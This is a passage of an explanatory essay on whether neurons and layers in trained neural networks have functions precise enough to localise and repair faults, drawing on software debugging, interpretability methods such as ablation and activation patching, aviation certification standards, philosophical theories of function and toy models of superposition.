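# Whether neurons and layers in neural networks have functions that allow faults to be located and fixed

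## How programs are debugged and what a trained network is made of

Debugging means finding out why a computer program goes wrong and fixing it. In ordinary software, the cause is often one part, sometimes a single line, that does not do what its author intended. A trained neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots and image classifiers, also has parts, such as neurons and layers, but no one wrote them to do particular jobs. The question is whether these parts nevertheless have functions, and whether those functions are precise enough for an engineer to trace a failure to one part and fix it there.

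Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define the function of a system as what people intend it to do, and its specification as the description of that function. A failure occurs when what the system delivers departs from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the internal error that leads to a failure, and it can lie dormant without producing one. Since a component is itself a system with its own components, the same terms apply to a whole program and to a ten-line subroutine. Programming textbooks use slightly different terms. Ko, in *Debugging*, calls the bad code a defect and reserves "fault" for the bad state that the code produces while it runs. Avižienis and colleagues' usage, in which the fault is the underlying defect, carries over more easily to networks.

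### A sorting program with one wrong line

Zeller, in *Scientific Debugging*, works through a short Python program that puts a list of numbers in order. It has two functions, and each carries a one-line specification. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
def insert(x, items):
    # Spec: given a sorted list, return a copy with x in its proper place
    if items == []:
        return [x]
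    first, rest = items[0], items[1:]
    if x <= first:
        return items + [x]
    return [first] + insert(x, rest)

def sort(items):
    # Spec: return the same elements in ascending order
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    return insert(items[0], sort(items[1:]))
```

The `sort` function sets the first element aside, sorts the rest by calling itself, and uses `insert` to put the first element back where it belongs. In a test, `sort([2, 1, 3])` returns [3, 1, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3].

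The failure alone does not show which of several calls went wrong. Zeller's method is to check whether each call that contributed to the bad result returned the right value. The last insertion used the output of `sort([1, 3])`, which was already wrong at [3, 1], so the error occurred before that insertion began. `sort([1, 3])` relied in turn on `sort([3])`, which correctly returned [3], and on `insert(1, [3])`, which returned [3, 1] instead of the [1, 3] its specification requires. The search stops there, because `insert(1, [3])` received correct input and calls nothing else. The only return line that ran during that call, `return items + [x]`, puts the new element at the end of the list, but an element smaller than the head belongs at the front. The repaired line is `return [x] + items`.

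Then the programmer reruns all the tests, including the ones that never failed. `sort([2, 1, 3])` now gives [1, 2, 3], and so does `insert(2, [1, 3])`, which used to give [1, 3, 2]. The program still sorts [3, 2, 1] correctly, as it did before the repair. When a list starts out in descending order, every element that `insert` handles is larger than everything already sorted, so the bad line never runs. A programmer who had tested only descending lists would have found nothing wrong.

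The programmer could make the failing test pass much more quickly by adding a line at the top of `sort` that returns [1, 2, 3] when the input is exactly [2, 1, 3], but the program would still get [1, 3] wrong. *Introduction to Debugging*, a chapter of an interactive textbook, lists this trick among its examples of how not to debug. Under its approach, the diagnosis must show both causality and incorrectness before anyone changes the code. Showing causality means explaining how the failure came about, so that the fix removes it. Showing incorrectness means explaining why the code at that place is wrong, so that the fix also takes care of related failures. The diagnosis is incomplete if a programmer finds a place where some change makes the failure disappear but cannot say what was wrong with the code there.

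### Four conditions for localised debugging

Localised debugging, then, is explaining a failure by the deviation of a particular part from its function, and fixing the failure at that part. The sorting program allowed it because four conditions held:

1. The part has a stated function. The specification of `insert` settles what the right answer is, whatever the code happens to return.
2. An engineer can check the part apart from the whole. `insert(1, [3])` runs on its own, and one can compare the result with the specification without looking at `sort`.
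3. The failure follows from the part's deviation. The wrong order in the final list came from the wrong order that `insert` produced.
4. A fix at the part leaves other behaviour intact. The tests that passed before the repair still pass after it.

Real software meets these conditions less neatly than a textbook program does. On the first condition, Ko points out that a defect exists only to the extent that the requirements are clear. Her example is a web application with security holes put there deliberately to teach students how to find them. The same code would be a serious defect in an online shop. Even when a program as a whole has clear requirements, its internal steps often do not. *Introduction to Debugging* notes that most programs have some specification for their inputs and outputs, but not necessarily for intermediate results, and that debugging would be trivial if intermediate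 results were specified too.

Checking the parts separately also gets harder as a program grows. Zeller thinks that checking a program call by call has not been shown to work well on real applications, and imagines a programmer having to say whether four megabytes of compiled code are correct. The method works best when functions communicate only through their arguments and results. In large programs, many functions instead change shared data structures, so checking one call means checking much of that shared data too.

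Faults are not always in one place, either. In *Are Faults Localizable?*, Lucia, Thung and colleagues (2012) examined 374 real bugs in three Java programs by hand. A third of the bugs involved a single line and 83% involved at most ten, but only 44% stayed within one method (the Java word for a function), and 27% were spread over more than one file. The largest, in a JavaScript interpreter, involved 957 lines. When it was unclear which lines were to blame, the researchers marked only one or a few, so if anything these figures overstate how local faults are. On whether repairs leave the rest of a program alone, Ko reports a study of bug fixes in open-source operating systems in which 27% of the incorrect fixes came from developers who had never before read the files they were changing.

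A neural network should therefore not be held to a higher standard than ordinary software, such as a Java program, in which the four conditions often hold to a useful degree.

### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the weights. The smallest unit that people usually single out is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes

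(0.34 × 0.2) + (−0.02 × 0.4) + (1.01 × 0.6) = 0.666.

The fixed function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron's activity is 0.666. Another neuron in the example gets the same inputs but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is about −3.02, so its activity is zero. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and their activities are the inputs to the next layer.

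Most language models use an arrangement of layers called the transformer. Many researchers have adopted the description of it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. It then sends these lists through a series of blocks, of which GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Each block contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, which is made up of neurons like the ones above and the weights that carry their activity back out. After the last block, the model converts the numbers at each position into a score for every token that could come next.

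What connects the blocks is the residual stream. Each token has a running list of numbers, and no layer replaces that list. A layer takes the list as its input, computes something, and adds the result:

stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the layer.

At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the earlier layers have added. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

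Attention layers move information from one token to another, which neurons in an MLP layer cannot do. Each attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, combines some information from their streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the token's own stream. Elhage and colleagues show that a transformer with no layers can predict the next token only from the present one. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but hardly anything more interesting. They also show that the output of an attention layer is the sum of what its heads contribute, which makes it easy to remove one head from the calculation and leave the others in.

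A layer has a definite input and output, so an engineer can run it alone, just as a programmer can run `insert` alone. But its input is the whole stream, in which the contributions of all the earlier layers are already added together, and its output matters only through what the later layers do with the new sum. Elhage and colleagues estimate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later layers contain as many again. Because all these neurons share the stream, the network is much closer to Zeller's large program with its shared data than to the sorting example. A single neuron may also take part in representing several unrelated things at once, an arrangement that researchers call superposition.

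### How training sets the weights

The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them; nobody chooses them by hand. Engineers supply a large set of examples and a loss function, which gives the network's output on each example a number that is larger the worse the output is. For a language model, the usual loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0.

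The next step is to work out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the standard algorithm for computing them, backpropagation, gets all of them in one backward pass through the network. Training then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size × gradient for that weight).

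Gradient descent repeats this over many examples. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, stress that one wrong prediction only moves the network closer to getting that case right. Engineers have to define "closer" by choosing the loss function.

The loss depends on the output of the whole network and has no term for what a particular neuron in the third layer should do. Training might make that neuron useful for detecting commas, for two unrelated things, or for nothing, and the loss is the same as long as the final output is equally good. An engineer can add terms that penalise certain kinds of internal activity, but ordinary training doesn't specify what each part should do.

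### Why the code is the wrong place to look

Neural networks run on surprisingly little code. Karpathy's *microgpt* contains a working GPT-type language model and everything needed to train it in 200 lines of plain Python, and he says any further code is for efficiency. *How Andrej Karpathy Built a Working Transformer in 243 Lines of Code* (Bansal, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. Karpathy's earlier program nanoGPT, which can train medium-sized models, has about 600 lines (Willison, 2023).

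The miniature model has 4,192 weights. It learns from a list of first names and then makes up new ones, one character at a time. At each step it chooses from 27 tokens, so random guessing gives a loss of −log(1/27), or about 3.3. Over 1,000 steps of training the loss drops to around 2.37, according to a passage of Karpathy's post that a commenter quotes in the discussion of b44's *Show HN*, a browser version of the program. The probability the model gives the correct next character therefore rises from just under 4% to about 9%, on a geometric average. The model gets noticeably better at names without any change to the code.

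Suppose the trained model proposes an implausible name. A programmer can step through the run with a debugger. The code for an MLP layer, which Bansal reprints, multiplies the incoming numbers by a stored table of weights, applies ReLU, multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the stream. The programmer will find that each line did what Karpathy intended. The same code would run if the training text had been recipes or case law, but the model would produce something different. Such code can have ordinary bugs, such as a wrong sign, and ordinary debugging will find them. But when a correctly written program produces a strange name, the cause lies in the 4,192 numbers and the examples that shaped them.

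Aravantinos and Diehl likewise point out, in the context of safety-critical software, that training changes only values in memory and leaves the code as it is. Engineers therefore lose the low-level requirements to which they would otherwise trace each piece of code, along with the low-level tests, the equivalent of checking `insert` by itself. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

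Researchers who want to know what the parts do must therefore reverse-engineer them. Sharkey and colleagues divide the job into breaking the network into components, forming a hypothesis about the role of each, and testing the hypothesis. The description of a part thus comes last, unlike in the sorting program, where the description of `insert` existed first and the programmer checked the code against it. Such a description gives the part's causal role, which is what it contributes to the network's behaviour. This role may be neither what a designer intended nor the reason training preserved the part.

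Researchers nevertheless already describe neural networks as having faults. *FairFLRep* (Openja, Arcaini and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of "fault localization and repair" for networks that treat people differently by race or gender. It defines the fault as the biased behaviour, which it takes to be embedded in certain neuron weights, and looks for the weights that contribute most to it. It judges correctness by measuring the fairness of the whole network's output. It does not separately specify what the suspect neurons should have computed, so the first of the four conditions is not met, even if the repair works well.

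### Ablation, activation patching and attribution

Most experiments on the parts of a network use one of three operations. To describe them, let *x* be an input and *h* the activity of some component while the network processes *x*. Let *y*(*x*) be a number the researcher reads from the output, such as the probability of the right answer, and let *y*(*x*; *h* ← *v*) be the same number when the researcher overwrites *h* with the value *v* and lets the calculation continue.

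Ablation replaces the component's activity with something uninformative, in the simplest case zero:

effect of ablation = *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*; *h* ← 0).

Instead of setting a component's activity to zero, some researchers replace it with the component's average activity or its activity on an unrelated input. Feucht and Bau describe a network that sorts photographs by type of scene and has a unit that responds to snow. Setting this unit to zero lowers the network's accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9 to 10%. The unit evidently matters for ski resorts, but the network keeps most of its accuracy without it, so other parts of the network must be enough to recognise many of them.

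Activation patching needs two inputs. The researcher runs the network on a second input *x′*, records the component's activity there, and copies it into the run on *x*:

effect of patching = *y*(*x*; *h* ← *h*(*x′*)) − *y*(*x*).

For example, *x* could be "The capital of Italy is", *x′* could be "The capital of France is", and *y* could be the probability of "Paris". If copying one attention head's activity from the run on *x′* into the run on *x* makes "Paris" much more likely, that head carries information related to which country the prompt names.

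Programmers do much the same thing. In another of Zeller's examples, a program that should print 11 and 14 in order prints 0 and 11. The programmer halts it just before the sorting begins, finds that the variable for the list's length is 3, changes it to 2 and lets the program continue. The output is now correct, which shows that the wrong length caused the failure. The programmer knows that 2 is the right length because two numbers went in, whereas in activation patching the new value is just what the component did in another run. A large effect is good evidence that the component influences the output, which bears on the third condition, but it does not establish that the old value was wrong.

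Attribution gives a component a score for how much it contributed. A common version multiplies its activity by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity:

attribution = *h* × ∂*y*/∂*h*.

The gradient is the rate at which *y* changes as *h* changes, so the product estimates how much *y* would fall if the component were ablated by setting *h* to zero. One backward pass gives a score for every component, while ablation requires a separate run for each. The estimate is exact only when *y* changes linearly with *h*. Suppose that *y* rises from 0 to 1 as *h* rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. If *h* is 3, a small change in *h* doesn't affect *y*, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero. Yet ablating the component would reduce *y* from 1 to 0.

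Researchers also compute such scores for a network's inputs, for example each pixel of a photograph, and present them as the reason for the network's answer. This is one kind of post hoc explanation, in which researchers use a method outside the original computation, after training, to explain an output.

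## Whether a learned part can have an intended function

Removing or overwriting a neuron can show what it contributes to the output, but whether that contribution is a fault depends on what the neuron was supposed to do. In safety-critical software, such as aircraft software, engineers write down early on what each piece of code is for, then link the code to that description.

### Tracing requirements to code

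Engineers call such a link a trace. In an example from Aravantinos and Diehl, a programmer writes a function, f_1456, to satisfy requirement REQ_123. The trace is a comment above the function that reads `[REQ_123]`. To write it, somebody had to look up the requirement and decide that it justified the code, though the trace doesn't prove that the function is right.

A requirement like "the function shall recognise obstacles in an urban context" is too general to attach to one piece of code, so engineers refine it. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, defines low-level requirements as those from which programmers can write source code "without further information". To write them, engineers must split the job into smaller functions, decide how these connect, and give each its own requirement. In the sorting program, "put the list in ascending order" would be a high-level requirement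 and the specification of `insert` a low-level one.

Traces are useful in both directions. A requirement with no code attached probably means that someone forgot to write a feature. Code with no requirement attached may be superfluous or, worse, may do something nobody wanted. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that although adding the comments is easy, covering everything is hard. Some low-level requirements, for instance, come from a design decision and have no higher-level requirement to trace to.

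### Why a neuron has no requirement to meet

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that this refinement cannot continue inside a neural network. If engineers could split the task into subtasks precise enough to program, they could write the program themselves. They use networks for tasks where this has failed, above all computer vision, where trained networks outperformed decades of hand-made designs. By their argument, a neuron has no low-level requirement to satisfy or violate, because nobody knows how to break the task down that far.

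That premise is not always true. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a function made by Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A conventional algorithm could do the job but would need a lot of computing, so Collins used a small neural network instead. The algorithm's steps give engineers a breakdown of the task, but a network can learn to give the same answers without following those steps. The algorithm therefore specifies what the whole network should do, but not what its neurons should do. Aravantinos and Diehl's conclusion still holds in this case, though the reason is now that ordinary training constrains only the output.

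Aravantinos and Diehl propose that engineers instead trace everything the training software needs to produce the weights: the training data, the architecture and the learning configuration, which includes the loss function, the step size and the random seed. They reason that these are the equivalent of low-level requirements, which are supposed to contain everything needed to produce the code. Every picture in the training data should then have a reason for being there. A reason as broad as "urban context" would justify all the pictures equally, so they propose an intermediate list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, to which engineers attach each picture. Engineers arrive at the architecture and the learning configuration by trial and error, so for these they propose tracing each version to the one before it, with a score that shows the improvement. They admit that a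 developer could cheat by handing over only the last version and presenting it as a lucky first attempt.

These traces can locate some faults. If a network misses obstacles at roundabouts and the data contain hardly any roundabouts, the shortage is a plausible cause. But that cause is in the data, and the remedy is to retrain the network, which may change every weight. Aravantinos and Diehl print the anonymous reviews that led a conference to reject their paper. One reviewer fairly objects that tracing data to requirements gives no confidence that the trained network will meet them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the same problem. Engineers can trace a requirement to training data and test cases, but typically not to the elements of the model that deal with it. They can show that the model handles particular examples, but not that it meets the requirement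 in general.

### Labelling neurons with features

A year before that paper, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) made a more ambitious proposal in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. They suggested replacing the trace from specification to code with a trace from neuron to feature. Engineers would label individual neurons with the conditions under which they can become active. In a driving network, one neuron's label might be "vehicle close on the left".

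The researchers tried their approach on a network that predicts suitable movements for a car on a motorway from 84 inputs, which cover the car's recent speeds, the nearest vehicles in each direction and the state of the road. They report that they could make the network only partly understandable, using techniques such as deconvolution, which projects a neuron's activity back onto the input to show what pattern activated it. Aravantinos and Diehl went further in 2018 and called it impossible, at least for now, to interpret the role of a particular neuron.

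Methods for describing the inside of a network have improved a great deal since then, but better descriptions don't remove the main difficulty. Suppose the neuron labelled "vehicle close on the left" also becomes active for a shadow alone. One engineer might say that the neuron has made a mistake, and another that the label was wrong and should have read "vehicle or shadow on the left". They could settle a similar dispute about `insert` by checking its specification, but the neuron has only a label that someone derived from its behaviour.

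Engineers could decide to adopt the label as a requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl accept something similar for data, where engineers may write the list of situations after seeing the pictures. The neuron would then have a real specification, and its response to the shadow would be a deviation. But the later layers learned to work with the neuron as it was, and they may compensate for its response to shadows or even depend on it. Making the neuron meet its new requirement could make the car drive worse. In the sorting program, the specification of `insert` was worth enforcing because `sort` relied on exactly that behaviour. Somebody would have to show by experiment that the later layers rely in the same way on the behaviour an adopted label describes.

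### What aviation standards ask for instead

Aircraft makers have to settle this question to satisfy a regulator. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) assumes that tracing trained weights to specific functions is practically impossible, and concludes that a learned model cannot meet the tracing objectives of DO-178C. It therefore proposes using learned models only in Level D software, the second lowest of five criticality levels, where the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The altitude function from Collins is also Level D, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has agreed with the company on the evidence required. Collins Aerospace (2023) calls the tracing objectives irrelevant for machine learning, on the grounds that layers, neurons and weights are not design choices that anyone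 could trace to specific requirements.

More critical software cannot avoid the objectives. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, has been working on the problem since 2019. Its planned standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from August, lists as one gap in current practice that the low-level design a machine develops is "not directly traceable to functional needs". The standard's first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change once they are in service, and only up to Level C, the middle level.

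The standard has not yet appeared. The slides, made while the committee was working through about 1,800 comments on an earlier draft, gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved the date to the third quarter of 2026. *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's half of the committee, still lists the document as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers to the draft in the AI rules it proposed in November 2025. Those rules are not final either. Comments on them closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond.

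Two published accounts of the draft process mention no requirement for an individual neuron or weight. The draft's basic unit is the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. The committee's slides define it as "a single entity for assurance purposes". *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) follows an interim version of the process from start to finish. The conditions in which the aircraft system will operate determine the conditions that the constituent must handle, which in turn determine the dataset. Engineers then design a model to meet the constituent's requirements, turn it into one or more exact descriptions, and implement those on the aircraft's hardware. The other account, by Bezzecchi and colleagues, outlines the same process.

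Some tracing is done at the level of weights, but for another purpose. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) calls for generated code that a reader can trace back to the trained model. This would help catch a weight copied wrongly into the aircraft's computer. If the weight was already unsuitable when training ended, the trace leads back to the same unsuitable number, with nothing earlier to compare it with.

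EASA's guidance focuses on tracing the data and the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, engineers must be able to reconstruct how each version of a model was produced, from raw data collection to the final training run, so that they can find the root causes of anomalies. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that this is because a model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and the way it learned. The FAA worries that the draft standard concentrates too much on the development process. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes, which also apply to the model as a whole.

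The aviation bodies have thus kept intended functions, but attached them to larger parts. An engineer can say that the constituent was supposed to detect a runway and failed, while the software around it worked. This is localised debugging, but only down to the level of the constituent. Even this can be difficult. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), automotive engineers said that the mixture of learned models and ordinary code makes it hard to trace the source when a system or module misses a performance target.

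### Causal roles and selected functions

Doctors say that a heart is failing even though nobody gave it a purpose in the way that a programmer gives `insert` one. Philosophers of biology have developed several accounts of how a part can have a function without a designer. If one of them applies to neurons in a trained network, the lack of written requirements may matter less.

Robert Cummins argues in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that a part has the function of doing something if it can do it in the system and this ability helps explain some capacity of the whole system. The heart has the function of pumping because pumping helps explain how blood circulates. This is the causal role described in the previous section. A neuron can have such a role regardless of its history, and ablation and activation patching experiments are well suited to finding it.

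But Cummins's definition makes it hard to see how a part could malfunction. A heart that can't pump lacks the capability to pump, so under the definition pumping is not its function, and it can't be failing at it. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Functions: Consensus Without Unity* (1993), proposes that a part malfunctions if it cannot do what other parts of the same type do in other systems. This works well for hearts, since there are billions of others to compare with, but it works for neurons only in special cases. A neuron in one network may have no counterpart in another network that started from different random weights. Copies of a single trained model do have matching neurons, so if a memory error corrupts a weight in one copy, an engineer can compare it with the rest and identify the faulty part. But the mistakes that engineers most want to fix are those that all the copies make because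 the model learned them in training, and these would not count as malfunctions.

Larry Wright's *Functions* (1973) defines a part's function by its history. A part has the function of doing something if it is there because it does that thing, and the thing is a result of the part's being there. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) develops a more detailed historical account, in which a part's function depends on what its ancestors did that explains why there are now more parts like them. Almost all sperm cells fail to fertilise an egg, but fertilising an egg is still their function because the few that succeeded are the reason sperm cells exist.

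A part can therefore keep its selected function after losing the ability to perform it, which is what malfunction requires. In *Malfunctions* (2000), Paul Sheldon Davies objects that if selection picks out hearts by their ability to pump, then a heart that can't pump was never a member of the selected group. Defenders of selected functions can answer that a defective heart is still a member because of its descent. This answer is convincing for organs, which are copied from generation to generation, but it is less clear what would take the place of descent for a neuron in a network that engineers train once.

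### Whether gradient descent gives a neuron a selected function

The obvious argument against selected functions in networks is that the loss scores only the final output. But evolution also works on whole organisms, and biologists still assign functions to hearts. Gradient descent is in one respect more precise than evolution, because it adjusts each weight separately, by minus the step size times that weight's gradient. For a small step, multiplying this adjustment by the gradient once more gives its approximate effect on the loss:

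change in loss = −(step size) × (gradient for that weight)².

A square is never negative, so each adjustment on its own lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged, at least on the examples used for that step. The final weight is its random starting value plus all these adjustments, each made because of its expected effect on the loss. This comes close to Wright's formula, since the weight has its value in large part because values in that direction lowered the loss.

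One may object that selection needs competitors. Gradient descent adjusts one network, by calculating what a small change would do and making that change, rather than selecting among rival networks. Justin Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), extends selected functions to things that do not reproduce, such as connections between brain cells, provided that they belong to a population in which some persist and others disappear because of what they do. Weight decay, a common addition to training, brings gradient descent closer to this picture by also shrinking every weight slightly at each step. A weight that makes no difference to the loss shrinks towards zero, while a useful weight persists because its effect on the loss produces a gradient that counteracts the shrinkage.

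The more serious problem is saying what a given neuron's selected function is. "Lowering the loss" is too general, because it applies to every neuron, just as "helping the animal survive" applies to every organ. Biologists can be more specific about hearts because hearts have pumped blood in many different bodies. A neuron has existed in only one network, which was changing along with it.

In the simplest case, a network's output is the sum of two neurons' activities, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. The neurons start at 0.5 and 0.1. The gradient is the same for both, so training raises each by 0.2, to 0.7 and 0.3. If the starting values had been swapped, the neurons would have finished at 0.3 and 0.7. If damage then lowers the first neuron from 0.7 to 0.5, the output drops to 0.8. The first neuron has malfunctioned in the sense that it no longer has the value training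 gave it. But raising the second neuron from 0.3 to 0.5 would bring the loss back to zero just as well as restoring the first. The loss depends only on the sum, and each neuron's share of that sum depends on where it started.

Millikan's idea of a derived function might help. A chameleon's skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has ever had before, so selection cannot have favoured that pattern in particular. The pattern still has a function, to match what the animal is sitting on, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing matches. Engineers use gradient descent to get networks that do well on their examples, so the weights it produces might inherit a purpose in the same way. But while a chameleon's skin can be checked against the branch, checking a neuron would require knowing what its activity ought to be, which depends on what all the other neurons are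 doing.

So it is reasonable to say that a trained neuron has a selected function, in a limited sense. This lets us call a neuron defective when something has altered it since training, but it doesn't give an engineer a statement of the right answer that can be checked without the rest of the program, as there was for `insert`.

### When the network has learned its lesson too well

Suppose a bank trains a network on its past lending decisions, and its staff used to turn down nearly everyone from one part of town. The network learns to do the same. One of its neurons responds to addresses in that area and lowers the applicant's score. By the standard of its selected function, this neuron works correctly, because responding this way lowered the loss. For the bank this is still a failure, because it wanted the network to judge whether people would repay.

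The fault seems to lie in the objective, since the bank trained the network to reproduce its old decisions and it did. Openja and colleagues, who propose a method for repairing unfair networks, would instead blame the weights that contribute most to the bias. Changing those weights may be a good remedy, and much cheaper than collecting new data. But it is more like changing a correct line of code because the customer has changed the requirements than like restoring a broken part. The distinction matters in practice because the bias will probably come back if the bank trains the network again on the same records.

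But the training data doesn't explain every failure. Cheng and colleagues wanted to ensure that their motorway network would never output a high leftward speed when there was a vehicle on the left. They first checked that the training data contained no such behaviour. Then they trained several networks of different sizes on the same data and translated each into a set of mathematical constraints, from which a program could calculate the highest leftward speed the network would ever output in that situation. This maximum ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second for five of the networks. For the largest, the program timed out before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed could never exceed 3 metres per second. The researchers were surprised that not all the networks could guarantee the safety property.

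The data were clean and the same for every network, so the fault is in a sense inside the networks that failed, because their weights allow outputs that the requirement forbids. But the requirement concerns the network's output, and the calculation that exposes a violation does not identify a neuron that should have behaved differently. The loss also did not contain the rule about vehicles on the left, so the networks could learn it only indirectly, from examples of good driving. Cheng and colleagues suggest building known rules of this kind into the training, but such a rule would still apply to the network as a whole. To give a particular neuron or layer a job that it could fail at, engineers would have to put that job into the training objective, as some do when they train networks to have separable parts.

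## Mathematical reasons why one part may have no single function

Even if nobody designed a neuron to have a particular function, a researcher can look for its causal role by removing it and seeing what changes. This can also fail, because a neuron may perform several functions at once, or one that another neuron could perform alone, and because in some layers the neurons are only one of many equally good ways to divide the activity into parts. Small examples are enough to show how each problem arises and how extensive it is.

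### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, study small networks that must squeeze a list of features into fewer neurons and then recover the list. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph, with a value between 0 (absent) and 1. The network gives each feature *i* a direction *w*ᵢ, which is a list with one number per neuron. The neurons' activity *h* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover feature *j*, the network compares *h* with that feature's direction:

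readout of feature *j* = ReLU(*w*ⱼ · *h*).

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. The full model also adds an adjustable constant to each readout, but the constant is zero in this example. The two neurons have no ReLU of their own, so their activity can be negative.

For three equally important and equally rare features, the best way to use two neurons is to spread the directions 120 degrees apart:

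*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), *w*₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If only the first feature is present, *h* is (1, 0). The first readout is 1, and ReLU changes the other two from −1/2 to 0. The same happens for the other features, so two neurons store three features without error as long as only one is present at a time. The table shows the three readouts before and after a researcher sets one neuron to zero.

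| Feature present | Both neurons intact | Neuron 1 zeroed | Neuron 2 zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 3/4, 0 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Third | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 3/4 | 0, 1/4, 1/4 |

Zeroing neuron 1 erases the first feature and reduces the readout of each of the other two to 3/4 of its original value. Zeroing neuron 2 leaves the first feature unchanged but makes the other two indistinguishable.

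Neuron 1 helps represent all three features, so calling it the detector for the first would be incomplete. Its activity is −1/2 whenever the second or third feature is present, and it supplies a quarter of the readout for each of those two. Neuron 2 has no feature of its own and serves mainly to distinguish the second from the third. Researchers call neurons like these, which respond to several unrelated features, polysemantic, and superposition is one explanation for them.

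If an engineer wants the network to ignore the first feature, zeroing neuron 1 will work, but it also weakens the other two features. The repair therefore fails the fourth condition for localised debugging, that other behaviour stays intact. A more careful repair would read out the first feature and subtract only that amount of (1, 0) from the activity. When only the second feature is present, the readout of the first is zero, so this repair leaves the activity unchanged. A feature can have a fairly distinct role even when no neuron does, although the repair is only approximate when several features are present together.

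Sharing neurons causes errors when features occur together. If the first two features are both present, *h* is (1/2, √3/2), and the network outputs half the correct value for each. If all three are present, their directions cancel and the network outputs zero for each. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is present with probability *p*, independently of the others. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is then 1.5*p*² + 1.5*p*³. If the network instead gave two features a neuron each and always output *p* for the third, the error would be *p*(1 − *p*). The two errors are equal at *p* = 1/3, and sharing gives the smaller error when *p* is below that. At *p* = 0.05, the error is about 0.004 with sharing and 0.048 without it. At *p* = 0.5, it is 0.56 with sharing and 0.25 without it.

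Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks trained to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Many features of real text are much rarer, since most words have nothing to do with, say, Martin Luther King. Networks also have room for many such features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

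Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, conclude that superposition leaves no single neuron with a clean functional role. The toy networks do not support so strong a claim. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that, in the same model, directions have to overlap only when the network represents more features than it has dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons a ReLU, some networks contained both neurons that served one feature and neurons that served many, with the most important features tending to get their own. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In the toy networks, penalising hidden activity removes superposition but raises the loss. The alternative is to leave the network as it is and use sparse autoencoders to search for the feature directions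 afterwards.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two neurons' activities, max(*h*₁, *h*₂), and both are 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither does anything, although together they produce the entire output. Networks can easily compute this maximum, since max(*h*₁, *h*₂) equals *h*₁ + ReLU(*h*₂ − *h*₁).

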